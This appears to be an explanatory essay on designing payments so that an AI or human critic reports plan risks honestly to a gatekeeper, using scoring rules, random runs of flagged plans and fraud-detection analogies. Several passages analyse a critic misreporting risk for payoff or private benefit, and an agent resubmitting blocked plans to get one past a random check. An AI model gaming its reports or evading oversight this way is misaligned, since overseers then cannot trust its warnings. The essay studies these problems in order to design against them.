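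The fee is an application of Theorem 4.4 in Chen and colleagues, which describes every payment scheme that makes a single adviser strictly honest under a given decision rule. Each scheme corresponds to a curve (or, with several actions, a surface) showing what an honest adviser expects to earn at each possible belief. The curve must be convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. It must also be flat with respect to beliefs about any action that has no chance of being taken under the decision rule.

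Theorem 4.4 applies only when telling the truth always scores strictly better in expectation than lying, so its curve can't have straight stretches. The fixed fee doesn't meet this condition, so it has to rely on the weaker version that Chen and Kash proved in 2011. That version allows straight stretches, where some lies score as well in expectation as the truth.

With a veto, the only belief that matters is the probability of harm. Above the limit, the plan never runs, so the curve of an honest critic's expected score against that probability must be flat there, at the height of the fee. A convex curve can't jump at the limit, so the fee must equal the honest score at that point. A convex curve also can't rise and then level off, so the expected score must never increase as the risk approaches the limit.

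At a limit of 0.2, the quadratic score meets these conditions, falling from 1 to 0.84 and then levelling off. At a limit of 0.7, it falls to 0.75 at a belief of 0.5 and then rises to 0.79, so no fee can meet the conditions. The asymmetric score falls from 1 to 0 and meets them at any limit.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, fit these results into a broader theory that also covers mechanism design, the branch of economics behind auctions. They show that when a scheme elicits only part of what someone believes, the curve must be flat across all beliefs that share a best report. For this gatekeeper, the best report for every belief above 0.2 is to object.

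### Warnings that all earn the same

The fee gives the gatekeeper correct decisions, but it pays the same amount for every warning. A critic that thinks a plan has a 0.25 chance of doing harm can report 0.99 and still collect 0.84. The gatekeeper therefore can't rely on the reported numbers for other purposes, such as deciding which blocked plans are worth redesigning, or which should run if the limit later rises to 0.3.

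A critic that blocks every plan scores 0.84 each time without examining any of them. Suppose half the plans have a 0.05 chance of doing harm and half have a 0.6 chance. A critic that can tell them apart has an expected score of 0.9525 on the safer plans and 0.84 on the others, for an average of about 0.90. This critic is worth $3,750 a plan to the gatekeeper, while the one that blocks everything is worth nothing. Yet it scores only about 0.06 more per plan on average, all of it from the plans it approves. If the effort of telling the plans apart outweighs that gain, the critic does better to block them all.

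The gatekeeper can subtract 0.84 from every payment, including the fee, without changing which report is best. A critic that blocks everything then earns nothing, and the gatekeeper can scale up the remaining payments to reward skill more. But a critic whose objections are all correct also earns nothing for them.

The fee also has to match the stakes. If a plan could gain $10,000 or lose $990,000, the limit on the chance of harm is 1% and the correct fee is about 0.99. If the gatekeeper keeps the fee at 0.84, a critic that believes the chance of harm is 0.05 can report 0.01, let the plan run and expect a score of about 0.95 instead of the fee. The gatekeeper then runs a plan that loses $40,000 on average. A single fee for all blocked plans is therefore safe only if they all have the same limit.

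### Paying the critic a share of the result

A gatekeeper that mainly wants good decisions could ask for a recommendation instead of a probability. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single expert a percentage of the realized profit and following its recommendation. With a 1% share in the running example, the critic gains $100 when a plan works, loses $400 when it does harm and gets nothing when the gatekeeper blocks it. The critic's expected payoff is $50 for a plan with a 0.1 chance of doing harm and −$200 for one with a 0.6 chance. It is positive for exactly the plans that the gatekeeper should run, and this remains true when the stakes change, so there is no fee to adjust.

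This works only if the critic bears its share of the losses. A critic that receives $100 for each success and pays nothing for harm never has a reason to object.

Chen and colleagues define a recommendation rule as a payment that makes the expert recommend the decision maker's preferred action. They prove that one exists exactly when a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences (with a technical condition at the extremes). This includes anyone who maximizes expected value, but not a decision maker who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either one, perhaps out of fairness. Under any scoring rule, the expert expects to be paid at least as much for the better-paying of the two actions as for the coin toss, so no payment can make it strictly prefer the toss.

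Paying the expert a percentage of profit gives the gatekeeper a recommendation but no forecast. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the gatekeeper can also give the expert a strict incentive to report the recommended action's expected utility honestly. It can't do this for anything else about the action without distorting the recommendation.

Two plans show how the proof works. Plan A has a 90% chance of gaining $10,000 and a 10% chance of losing $40,000. Plan B is equally likely to gain $10,000 or break even. Both are worth $5,000 on average.

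Suppose plans A and B each have a 50% chance of success. An expert that describes its recommended plan honestly must expect the same pay from recommending either one. If A paid more and B's chance rose to 50.1%, the decision maker would want the expert to recommend B. But such a small change would hardly affect the expert's pay, so the expert would still recommend A. The same argument rules out B paying more.

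Under plan C, a coin toss decides whether A or B is carried out. C has a 70% chance of gaining $10,000, a 25% chance of breaking even and a 5% chance of losing $40,000. It is also worth $5,000, so an honest description of it must earn the same expected pay, K, as an honest description of A or B. K is the average of what C's description earns when A is carried out and what it earns when B is. Neither amount can be more than K, because an honest description of A or B earns K and no lie can earn more. Since the two amounts average K, both must equal K. An expert that recommends A can therefore describe it as C, halving the stated chance of a $40,000 loss, and expect the same pay.

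When a plan can only succeed or do one kind of harm, the gatekeeper loses nothing by learning only the plan's expected utility, because that determines the probability of harm. This becomes a limitation when the harm can vary in size, because the gatekeeper can't reward the critic for an honest account of a recommended plan's worst case without also giving the critic a reason to recommend predictable plans over better ones.

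Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every payment scheme that gives the expert no reason to mislead amounts to giving or selling it shares in the project, at prices that rise as it buys more. Othman and Sandholm's rule is an example. Suppose a share pays 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reporting a success chance of r is equivalent to buying 2r shares for a total of r², with the price per share rising steadily from 0 to r. An expert that believes the chance is 0.9 keeps buying until the price reaches 0.9, so the price at which it stops reveals its belief. It then holds 1.8 shares that cost 0.81 in total, and it expects a profit of 0.81.

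The fixed fee can be explained the same way. To the gatekeeper with a limit of 0.2, a blocked plan is $40,000 better than a harmful one and $10,000 worse than a successful one, so it is worth 0.8 on a scale from 0 (harmful) to 1 (successful). A critic that recommends blocking buys 1.6 shares for a total of 0.64. Each share pays 0.8, so the critic receives 1.28 and makes a profit of 0.64, which equals the asymmetric rule's fee at that limit.

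The expert must therefore never profit from the project's failure, as a short seller would. The quadratic score violates this condition, because a critic that reports a harm probability of 0.7 and lets the plan run scores higher if the harm occurs than if it doesn't.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also cover decision makers that get their own information after hearing the expert, such as a gatekeeper that inspects the plan. In their approach, the critic recommends a decision for each possible inspection result, such as running the plan if the inspection is clean and blocking it otherwise. A critic that receives a fixed share of the outcome's value has an incentive to recommend the best decision for each result.

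Shares have a weakness that mirrors the fixed fee's. If every plan has a 0.05 chance of doing harm, a critic with a 1% share earns an average of $75 a plan by approving them all, which the gatekeeper could have done without a critic. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their schemes generally give positive expected rewards even to experts whose information turns out to be worthless. They suggest basing the size of an expert's share on how much the decision maker would have paid in advance for the information. That is hard to do if the decision maker doesn't know what an expert could find out or how much effort it would take. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study that situation and look for the payment scheme that falls least short of the ideal in the worst case.

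A share also gives the critic a goal of its own, because it rewards the critic for bringing about profitable results, whereas a scoring rule rewards it for accuracy. This fits poorly with the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* for a critic that predicts but pursues no goals.

### A critic with a stake in the decision

So far, the critic has cared only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers experts who also care what the decision maker does. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster may be related to the hall's owner and so want the mayor to choose the hall.

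Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 0.5, and the forecaster values the rental as much as 0.3 points of score. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4, it expects to earn 0.76 under the quadratic score by reporting honestly. By reporting just above 0.5, it expects a score of about 0.75 plus the 0.3 it gains from the rental, so it exaggerates.

Boutilier solves this by subtracting the expert's private benefit from its pay. If the mayor deducts 0.3 whenever she rents the hall, exaggerating is worth only 0.75 in total, so the forecaster tells the truth. He proves that every payment that keeps such an expert honest is an ordinary proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision taken. The expert doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide.

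In Boutilier's model, the weather doesn't depend on the mayor's choice and everyone sees it, so the mayor never has to score a forecast without an outcome. But the same deduction works with a fixed fee for blocked plans. Suppose the critic is a safety consultant who gets follow-up work, worth 0.1 points to her, whenever the gatekeeper blocks a plan. With the usual fee of 0.84, objecting is worth 0.94 to her in total, so she objects to any plan with a risk above about 0.06. Cutting the fee to 0.74 restores the correct limit of 0.2.

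The gatekeeper will rarely know the consultant's interest exactly. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's benefits to within a range of width δ, the expert can never gain more than 2δ by lying. The lies also tend to affect close decisions, where a mistake does the decision maker the least harm. Suppose the gatekeeper knows only that the consultant's interest is worth between 0 and 0.1, and deducts 0.05. If the true figure is 0.1, she objects to plans with a risk above about 0.13. If it is 0, she lets through plans with a risk of up to about 0.28. Either way, the average cost of a wrong decision is at most about $4,200.

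A deduction can also leave the expert worse off than if it had stayed silent and hoped for the decision it wanted. Preventing that may require paying the expert as much as it stands to lose from the decision, so Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests are small or close to the decision maker's, or who must take part. An AI critic must take part if its operator runs it on every plan. But although a gatekeeper can ask a consultant about her other contracts, it has no comparable way to find out how much an AI critic values having its objections obeyed.

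## How does running some flagged plans at random make honest warnings pay?

A gatekeeper that stops every plan that draws an objection can't check whether the warnings were right, so it has to give every warning the same score. If it sometimes runs a flagged plan anyway, it can reward accuracy. It must choose those plans at random, with a known probability, and adjust the scores for that probability.

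Chen, Kash and colleagues worked out the adjustment in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), answering a question Chen and Kash had left open. The decision maker gives every action a nonzero chance of being chosen, draws one at random, and divides each expert's score by the chance of the action drawn. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

### Dividing by the chance

In the earlier example, a company is choosing between solar and wind. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two fifths for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. Suppose the company now picks the source with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

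If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast, wind becomes the favourite. The correction gains the expert an average of 2/9 of a point (about 0.222) when the company tries solar, but the company now tries solar only one time in ten. If the expert also lowers the wind forecast from 0.4 to a false 0.3, solar becomes the favourite. The expert loses an average of 0.02 points for the false forecast when the company tries wind.

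| | Honest report | False report about wind |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary scores** | 0.1 × 0.222 = 0.022 | 0.9 × 0.222 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.198 |
| **Scores divided by the chance** | 0.222 | 0.222 − 0.02 = 0.202 |

If the company runs some flagged plans at random but doesn't weight the scores, lying still earns the critic about nine times as much as telling the truth. Teschner and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. If the company also divides each score by the chance that the plan would be run, lying can only lower the critic's expected score.

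The proof takes one line. If the company takes an action with chance d, and the expert expects its forecast for that action to score s, the forecast adds

d × (s / d) = s

to the expert's expected pay. The chance cancels. Added up over all the actions, the expert expects exactly what it would get if the company tried everything and scored every forecast, so it gains nothing by steering the decision.

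Any strictly proper scoring rule works here, including the quadratic and logarithmic rules that gave an adviser an incentive to promote a predictable failure. With weighting, the forecasts for both actions count in full on average, whichever action the decision maker prefers.

The cancellation also protects a forecast if later traders change the chances. Chen and colleagues point out that the company can even set the chances after reading the final forecasts, as long as none is zero and it uses the same chances in the scoring. But the guarantee covers only one forecast at a time, so a trader who trades twice may still profit by misleading the others first and correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market.

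Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students study those and neglect the rest. Suppose a test has five questions, and the assistant grades the first with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A mark on the first question then adds six times as much to a student's expected score as a mark on any other. If the assistant instead divides each mark by the probability of grading that question, students have no reason to favour the first. A student who would get eight out of ten on every question expects a score of 40 out of 50, the same as if every question were graded.

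### Why no action can have zero chance

A decision rule has full support if it gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts report. With the weighting, any such rule can support strict honesty. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse for decision markets, that strict honesty requires full support. If some final forecast gives wind no chance of being chosen, two traders who disagree only about wind have the same expected pay for any given report. As with a deterministic rule, no payment can then give both a strict reason to be honest.

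In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight reaches a closely related result by a different argument. Suppose a market cancels all bets when the final price is below some level. Two bidders who agree on everything that would happen above that level but disagree about what would happen below it will pay the same price for the contract, even though they hold different views of the action. No payout formula can change this. Dynomight says fixes exist but "None are free". Hanson, who disputes much of the argument, agrees that prices conditional on random decisions would solve the problem.

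With only one expert, there is a small exception to the need for full support, which means giving every action some chance of being picked. In an example from Chen and Kash, the decision maker picks each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If an expert gives solar 0.6 and wind 0.2, the company picks solar three times in four. If the expert gives wind zero, the company never tries it, so the rule doesn't have full support. The expert still has a strict incentive to be honest. Under Chen and Kash's payment for this rule, an expert who believes the chances are 0.6 and 0.2 expects 0.40 for reporting them honestly and 0.36 for falsely reporting zero for wind, even though nobody would discover the lie.

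This works because the chance of a test shrinks smoothly to zero as the forecast does. A rule that drops wind as soon as its forecast falls below 0.2 would fail. Chen and colleagues prove that under any strictly honest scheme for one expert, every report that rules out an action is arbitrarily close to reports that rule out none. They doubt the exception has much practical use.

### A veto with a 2% draw

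To apply the weighting, the gatekeeper with a limit of 0.2 can run every plan with a reported risk of 0.2 or less and score the critic with the usual S = 1 − (o − p)². It runs each flagged plan at random with probability 0.02. If it runs the plan, it multiplies S by 50, which is 1 / 0.02. Otherwise it blocks the plan and scores the critic 0.

Suppose the critic believes a plan has a 0.3 chance of doing harm.

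| Reported p | Chance that the plan runs | Score if it runs and does harm | Score if it runs and does no harm | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| **0.3** | **0.02** | **25.5** | **45.5** | **0.79** |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 0.43 |

The critic's expected scores are the same as if every plan ran. Under the fixed fee, reports of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 would all have earned 0.84. With random runs, exaggerating lowers the critic's expected score, so the gatekeeper can rely on its reports for blocked plans too.

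Weighting also keeps the constant in the scoring formula from affecting the critic's incentives. When blocked plans went unscored, a gatekeeper that recorded penalties, −(o − p)², led the critic to object to everything, because blocked plans carried no penalty. With the 2% draw and a weight of 50, objecting no longer avoids the expected penalty. If the critic believes the risk is 0.1, its expected score is −0.09 when it reports 0.1. If it reports 0.3 to get the plan blocked, its expected score is 0.02 × 50 × −(0.09 + 0.04), or −0.13.

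The gatekeeper always runs cleared plans, so it has no chance of blocking a plan when p is 0.2 or less. This doesn't violate the full-support theorem, because the theorem's proof needs two experts who disagree about the outcome of an action that has zero chance of being taken. Experts can't disagree about the outcome of blocking, since a blocked plan always leaves things as they were. The critic predicts only what happens if the plan runs, so only "run" needs a positive chance under every report.

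If blocking a plan had uncertain effects, the gatekeeper would need to test those too. For example, refusing a security patch leaves open a hole that attackers may or may not find. If a critic had to forecast both the patched and the unpatched system, each would need some chance of being tested, so the gatekeeper would have to hold back a few patches it wanted to install.

The reward for careful work rises slightly. In the earlier mix, half the plans have a 0.05 chance of harm and half have a 0.6 chance. A critic that can tell them apart now has an expected reward of about 0.86 per plan, compared with 0.78 for one that reports the average chance for every plan. The gap is about 0.08, up from 0.06 under the fixed fee, and some of it now comes from the warnings.

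Running some flagged plans at random does not remove motives that come from outside the score. Reporting 0.2 instead of 0.3 lowers the critic's expected score by only 0.01, so a critic that gains even 0.02 points of private benefit from seeing the plan run will understate the risk. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) examines a case of this kind, in which an AI agent reports its confidence and the report determines how much it may do without approval. The paper names full support with inverse-probability weighting as the known remedy when the scoring itself creates the distortion. Weighting has nothing to correct in the paper's own setting, because every report already gets a score and the temptation to misreport comes from the task reward, which the agent earns only with approval.

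### Blocking good plans at random

Hanson has suggested randomizing in the other direction. His *Decision Selection Bias* discusses the distortion seen in the Manifold coin experiment, which arises when news can arrive between the forecast and the decision. He had earlier proposed rolling two dice before a decision and, if both came up one, letting a coin toss decide. If forecasts count only in those cases, the decision maker's reasons can't distort them.

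He considers random decisions effective but expensive. He suggests a cheaper version, in which a system that adopts proposals based on market forecasts randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. In the running example, the gatekeeper forgoes an average of $5,000 by blocking a plan with a 0.1 chance of harm, and loses an average of $20,000 by running one with a 0.6 chance.

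The saving comes from testing what happens without a change, which the gatekeeper learns by blocking a plan it would have run. For the payment software, that means watching the old version work as it did last month. The plans that the critic warned about all stay blocked, so a report of 0.6 still can't be tested. Hanson says that the 5% rule leaves forecasts about adopting a proposal open to bias.

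A commenter on the post asked whether the forecasts would have to be conditional on the decision being random. That seems right whenever the proposal might also be rejected on its merits. If it has an even chance of acceptance, the rule rejects it at random 2.5% of the time and on its merits 50% of the time, so only about one rejection in twenty-one is random. The dice version avoids this problem, and so does the 2% draw, because a flagged plan can't run any other way.

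### Large payments and noisy scores

A low run probability spares the gatekeeper most of the harm that flagged plans would do, but it raises the most the critic can earn for a single plan, which is 50 points at 2% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Suppose the critic is a human adviser paid $100 a point. An honest report of 0.3 costs the gatekeeper $79 on average at either setting, but the gatekeeper must be ready to pay up to $5,000 for one plan at 2% and $100,000 at 0.1%. Chen and colleagues proved in their 2011 paper that if a strictly honest decision market lets the chance of some action get arbitrarily close to zero, its worst-case payment has no upper limit.

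The same paper gives a rule, called approx-max, for a decision maker with a fixed budget. For each action, the rule takes the largest possible payment before weighting and divides it by the budget to get the smallest chance that action can be given. The preferred action also gets all the chance left over. With three energy sources, a largest payment of 1 point each and a budget of 20 points, each source gets at least 0.05. These minimums add up to 0.15, so the favourite gets the remaining 0.85 on top of its own 0.05, for a total of 0.90. If the budget were only 2 points, each of the three sources would need a chance of at least 0.5, which is impossible, so the company would have to scale down the scores.

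The rule is the best available for a decision maker that cares about average results, because weighting keeps the experts' expected reward the same whatever the chance of choosing each option. The decision maker can therefore improve only the quality of the decision. For the gatekeeper, a budget of 50 points per plan means running flagged plans with a probability of at least 0.02, and doubling the budget halves that minimum.

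Running so few flagged plans also makes the estimate of their harm rate noisy. Out of 1,000 flagged plans, the 2% draw runs about 20, though chance can easily make it 12 or 28. If the true rate of harm among flagged plans is 60%, 20 runs estimate it with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The gatekeeper can then be fairly confident that the rate is well above its 20% limit, but it can't tell 60% from 50%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 96 runs, which requires about 4,800 flagged plans.

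The critic's score is even noisier. If each of the 1,000 plans has a 0.6 chance of harm, an honest critic's expected total is 760 points, with a standard deviation of about 170. A critic that always reports 0.9 has an expected total of 670. Exaggerating lowers the expected score, but chance can easily hide the difference across 1,000 flagged plans.

Constants no longer affect which report is best, so the gatekeeper can remove much of this noise by subtracting 0.84, the old fixed fee, from every score before weighting. The honest critic's total then varies by about 28 points instead of 170, because most of the earlier variation came from how many plans happened to run. Large losses are still possible, since a single flagged plan can now add 8 points to the critic's total or take away 42, and both figures still grow as the run probability falls.

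These proofs also assume an expert that cares only about its average pay. If its belief is 0.3, an honest report gives it a 98% chance of receiving nothing and a 2% chance of a large payment. Reporting 0.2 instead guarantees a modest payment, either 0.36 or 0.96, and lowers its average pay by only 0.01. Many human advisers would take the safe option, and a cap on payments would push any critic toward it too.

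### Trading contracts on a flagged plan

Most prediction market users trade contracts rather than report probabilities. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) adapt the weighting to this format. Each contract names an action and an outcome. If the decision maker takes that action and the outcome follows, the contract pays 1 divided by the probability of taking that action. Otherwise, it pays nothing.

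If a flagged plan has a 2% chance of being run at random, a contract on harm pays $50 if the plan runs and does harm. When the risk of harm from running the plan is 0.6, the contract pays out 1.2% of the time and is worth 60 cents on average, so its price can be read as a probability. A trader who puts the risk at 0.7 values the contract at 70 cents and buys it at 60. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader who moves the price this way has the same expected profit as an expert who makes the same change to a forecast under weighted scoring.

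The buyer gets no refund if the gatekeeper blocks the plan, which is the main difference from Hanson's cancelled bets. In effect, each trade combines a weighted score with a fair lottery ticket that usually loses. This suits traders who want to limit their losses, since nobody can lose more than the purchase price, however unlikely the plan is to run.

That moves the risk to whoever runs the market. If traders buy 1,000 contracts on harm at around 60 cents, the organizer takes in about $600 and owes $50,000 if the plan runs and does harm. Traders can buy any number of contracts, so a deposit fixed in advance may not cover the debt. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a reversed design in which traders sell contracts to the organizer. The organizer then knows its largest possible loss at the start, and the traders carry the liability. They also suggest that outside insurers could take on the lottery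 part of the trades, which would let a decision maker give the actions it dislikes a smaller chance of being chosen, though they concede that real insurers would probably want a fee.

### Believing in the draw

By the time of the random draw, the gatekeeper has already heard the warning. If it runs the plan, it expects to lose money and will learn only whether the critic was right. A project manager in the same position would have to hire the developer who looks slower, which the 2011 paper calls "simply not credible behavior". The paper concludes that decision markets probably need a more believable mechanism before anyone will use them.

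According to Wang and Pfeiffer, experts don't have to know the exact decision rule. They only have to trust that it gives every action some chance of being chosen, because the weighting corrects for the actual chances. But a critic has good reason to lie if it suspects that the gatekeeper runs flagged plans with a different chance from the one used in the weighting. Suppose the gatekeeper multiplies scores by 50, which is right if flagged plans run 2% of the time, but the critic thinks they run only 1% of the time. It then expects half the proper score for any objection, and it does better to report 0.2 for every plan with a risk between 0.2 and about 0.86. If it thinks they run 4% of the time, it expects double the proper score for any objection, so it objects to everything.

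It takes a long track record to show whether the draw is genuine. Even if it is, 100 flagged plans in a row will go unexecuted about 13% of the time. For 200 plans, the figure is below 2%, so suspicion is reasonable. A gatekeeper made of a few lines of code has an advantage over a manager because it can make the draw and start the plan before anyone can reconsider, and an outsider can inspect the code.

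Subtracting 0.84 before weighting also protects this gatekeeper if the critic doubts that flagged plans are really run at random. A critic that believes they never run expects 0 for any objection and an honest score minus 0.84 for a plan it lets through. This is the same choice it faces under the fixed fee, so it still objects to the right plans, and only its exact numbers become unreliable. The decisions stay correct if the critic suspects any run probability from zero to the stated 2%, but not above it.

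The draw also has to be final. Suppose it selects 20 flagged plans, 12 of which would do harm, and an engineer cancels the ten that seem worst. If nine of those ten were harmful, three of the remaining ten do harm, so the recorded rate of harm is 30%, even though the critic correctly reported 60%. Plans the engineer would always cancel have no chance of running, whatever probability the code assigns them. A critic that learns from such scores will lower its estimates until they match the rate of harm among the plans the engineer lets run.

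## What does it cost to let flagged plans run?

Out of 1,000 flagged plans, about 20 run under the 2% draw. If 60% of flagged plans are harmful, about 12 of the 20 lose a total of $480,000 and the other eight gain a total of $80,000, so the test costs the gatekeeper $400,000. If only 10% are harmful, two plans lose a total of $80,000 and 18 gain a total of $180,000. The gatekeeper then makes $100,000 from the test and learns that blocking the other 980 plans gave up about $4.9 million.

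| Share of flagged plans that would do harm | Average result of one run | Result of 20 test runs | Effect of blocking the other 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | −$20,000 | −$400,000 | Avoids a loss of $19.6 million |
| **25%** | −$2,500 | −$50,000 | Avoids a loss of $2.45 million |
| **20%** | $0 | $0 | No difference |
| **10%** | +$5,000 | +$100,000 | Forgoes a gain of $4.9 million |

On average, the test loses money only if the gatekeeper is right to block these plans.

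### When a test is worth its price

That depends on how likely the critic is to be wrong and on how many later plans the answer will affect. Suppose the gatekeeper thinks there is a chance c that only 10% of flagged plans are harmful, and that otherwise the figure is 60%. Twenty runs will nearly always settle it, because about two plans do harm in one case and about twelve in the other. If the figure turns out to be 10%, the gatekeeper stops blocking such plans and gains an average of $5,000 from each of the next N. The test is worth its price when

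c × (100,000 + 5,000N) > (1 − c) × 400,000.

If the answer will affect 100 later plans, c has to be above 40%. For 1,000 plans it has to be above about 7%, and for 10,000 plans less than 1% is enough. A company that sees a handful of flagged plans a year has little to learn from the draw at this price, while a company with a steady stream of them should test even a critic that it mostly trusts. (This counts only what the gatekeeper learns. The draw also gives the critic a reason to report honestly, which has some value even if every test confirms the warnings.)

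If a harmful plan could lose $990,000 instead of $40,000, and 60% of flagged plans are harmful, each run loses an average of $590,000. The $400,000 budget that covered 20 runs would then cover less than one, so the probability of running a flagged plan would have to fall from 2% to about 0.07%.

The gatekeeper also needs more evidence when the stakes are high. At a possible loss of $990,000, the limit on the probability of harm drops from 20% to 1%. To show with 95% confidence that a type of plan's probability of harm is below the limit, the gatekeeper needs 14 runs without any harm at 20% and about 300 at 1%.

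Most gatekeepers would see plans with a mixture of stakes. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 flagged plans cost $20,000 on average to test and the other 100 cost $590,000. If every plan had the same run probability, it would have to be about 0.5% to stay within $400,000, which pays for about five runs. The gatekeeper can do better by giving expensive plans a lower probability than cheap ones. Halving a plan's run probability halves the expected cost of testing it but doubles the noise it adds to the weighted results. For a given budget, the estimate is therefore least noisy when the run probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost of a run. That gives the cheaper plans a chance of about 1.4% and the expensive ones about 0.25%. The same $400,000 then pays for nearly 13 runs, and the variance of the estimate falls by almost half.

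The expected cost also depends on the probability of harm that the warning reports. In the original example, if the reports are accurate, running a plan with a 0.25 chance of doing harm loses $2,500 on average, and running one with a 0.9 chance loses $35,000. One test at 0.9 therefore costs as much as fourteen at 0.25.

### Letting suspected card fraud through

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how Stripe, the payments company where he worked, handles this trade-off. In his illustration, Stripe blocks every payment that its fraud model scores above 50. A year later, it trains a new model on the payments that went through, and the new model performs much worse because the first had removed most of the obvious fraud from the data. Manapat wrote in the abstract of an earlier version of the talk that a model trained this way will be biased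 towards the fraud that the old one missed.

An operator may underestimate how often a model raises false alarms. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) reports a simulation of a fraud system in which some labels become unreliable once the model is in use. The operator believes the system wrongly flags 5% of genuine transactions, but the true rate is much higher.

The simplest remedy in Manapat's talk is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. In his invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50 and are flagged. The company lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 flagged payments, so the company estimates that 80,000 of the flagged payments were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through. The model therefore catches about 89% of all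 fraud, and about 80% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. When the company trains the next model, it gives each of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20.

Manapat then improves on the flat 5%. He would let through many payments that score just above the limit, fewer at 60, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100, because a payment that scores 51 could easily be genuine and one that scores 100 almost certainly isn't. He imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses and wants to spend it where the model's predictions are least certain. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) similarly advises accepting suspicious transactions where the expected cost is lower or the prediction is less certain. An AI critic's gatekeeper could also let plans run less often as the critic's predicted risk rises. Weighted scoring still rewards honesty when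 the probability of running a plan depends on the critic's report, as long as that probability never reaches zero.

When Stripe began tracking its model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, the curve made the estimates unstable. A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of going through counts as 10,000 payments when it does, so the whole estimate moved when one such payment entered or left the window.

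Repeated attempts were another difficulty, because someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of being let through, at least one gets through about 40% of the time. Manapat's solution is to make one draw for the whole checkout session. The same precaution matters for an AI agent that can revise a blocked plan and submit it again, as the agents in the OSGuard benchmark can. With a separate 2% draw each time, an agent that submits 50 versions of a bad plan has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The gatekeeper should therefore draw once for each task and apply the result to every version.

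In *How we built it*, Stripe says that around one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that its fraud detection system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures are right, a million payments contain about 1,000 frauds, and the system also blocks about 1,000 legitimate payments. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of its objections would be false alarms. The shops that use the system can't check this themselves. Stripe warns in its documentation that businesses writing their own rules for allowing payments can't know which blocked charges would have turned out to be fraudulent.

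The travel site Booking.com labels a small random sample of all its traffic, which it calls a control group. In *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection*, Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues (2024) compared models trained with and without the company's other labelled data. That data held tens of millions of cases, ten to a hundred times as many as the control group, but the company's selection procedures had skewed it.

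Adding the skewed data made the model worse. A model trained only on the control group scored 0.471 on average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fraud above genuine activity. With the skewed data included, the score dropped to 0.441. Weighting each case by the inverse of its estimated chance of getting a label, to correct the skew, raised the score only to 0.442. This is some evidence for choosing the run probability in advance, because the gatekeeper then knows the right weight without estimating it.

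Krutikov and colleagues also found a way to use fewer random cases. They first trained a larger model on all the data without the labels, then finished its training on the control group. With 60–70% of the control group, it practically matched the earlier model trained on all of it. They note that a larger control group improves the model but adds costs and risks, which they don't quantify.

### Lending to people below the cut-off

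Lenders have mostly tried to avoid such tests by using reject inference, a family of methods for estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest version trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label the rejected ones as good or bad, and trains a new model on both groups. If the first model is wrong about a type of rejected applicant, the second learns the same mistake. A variant called parceling assumes that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones with the same score, but the lender has to guess how much more often.

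To find out whether these methods work, someone has to lend to people the model would reject. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a trial in which a lender approved small loans at random. Kozodoi and colleagues know of only one other group with similar data. Most earlier studies tested reject inference on accepted applicants, which the paper shows can give misleading results.

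Reject inference was difficult when tested on the random loans, and had "modest potential" to improve a lender's model. The researchers got more from a method that estimates how well a model would perform on all applicants, including rejected ones. Using it to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. A lender may therefore gain more from knowing how well its model performs than from trying to fill in the missing outcomes.

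Lenders can get an unbiased sample by approving applicants at random, but *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a sample costly and proposes a substitute measure for lenders that don't have one. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of mortgage lending, instead looks at whether applicants repaid their other debts. More than 90% had at least one other loan on their credit report. Rejected borrowers leave a record when they borrow elsewhere, but most blocked plans leave no comparable record because nobody else tries to run them.

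Random testing suits card payments and small loans because there are huge numbers of them, one bad case costs the company little, and money can make up for most of the harm. Its success there is little evidence that it would suit a plan that could lose a company's entire customer database.

### Apple tasting

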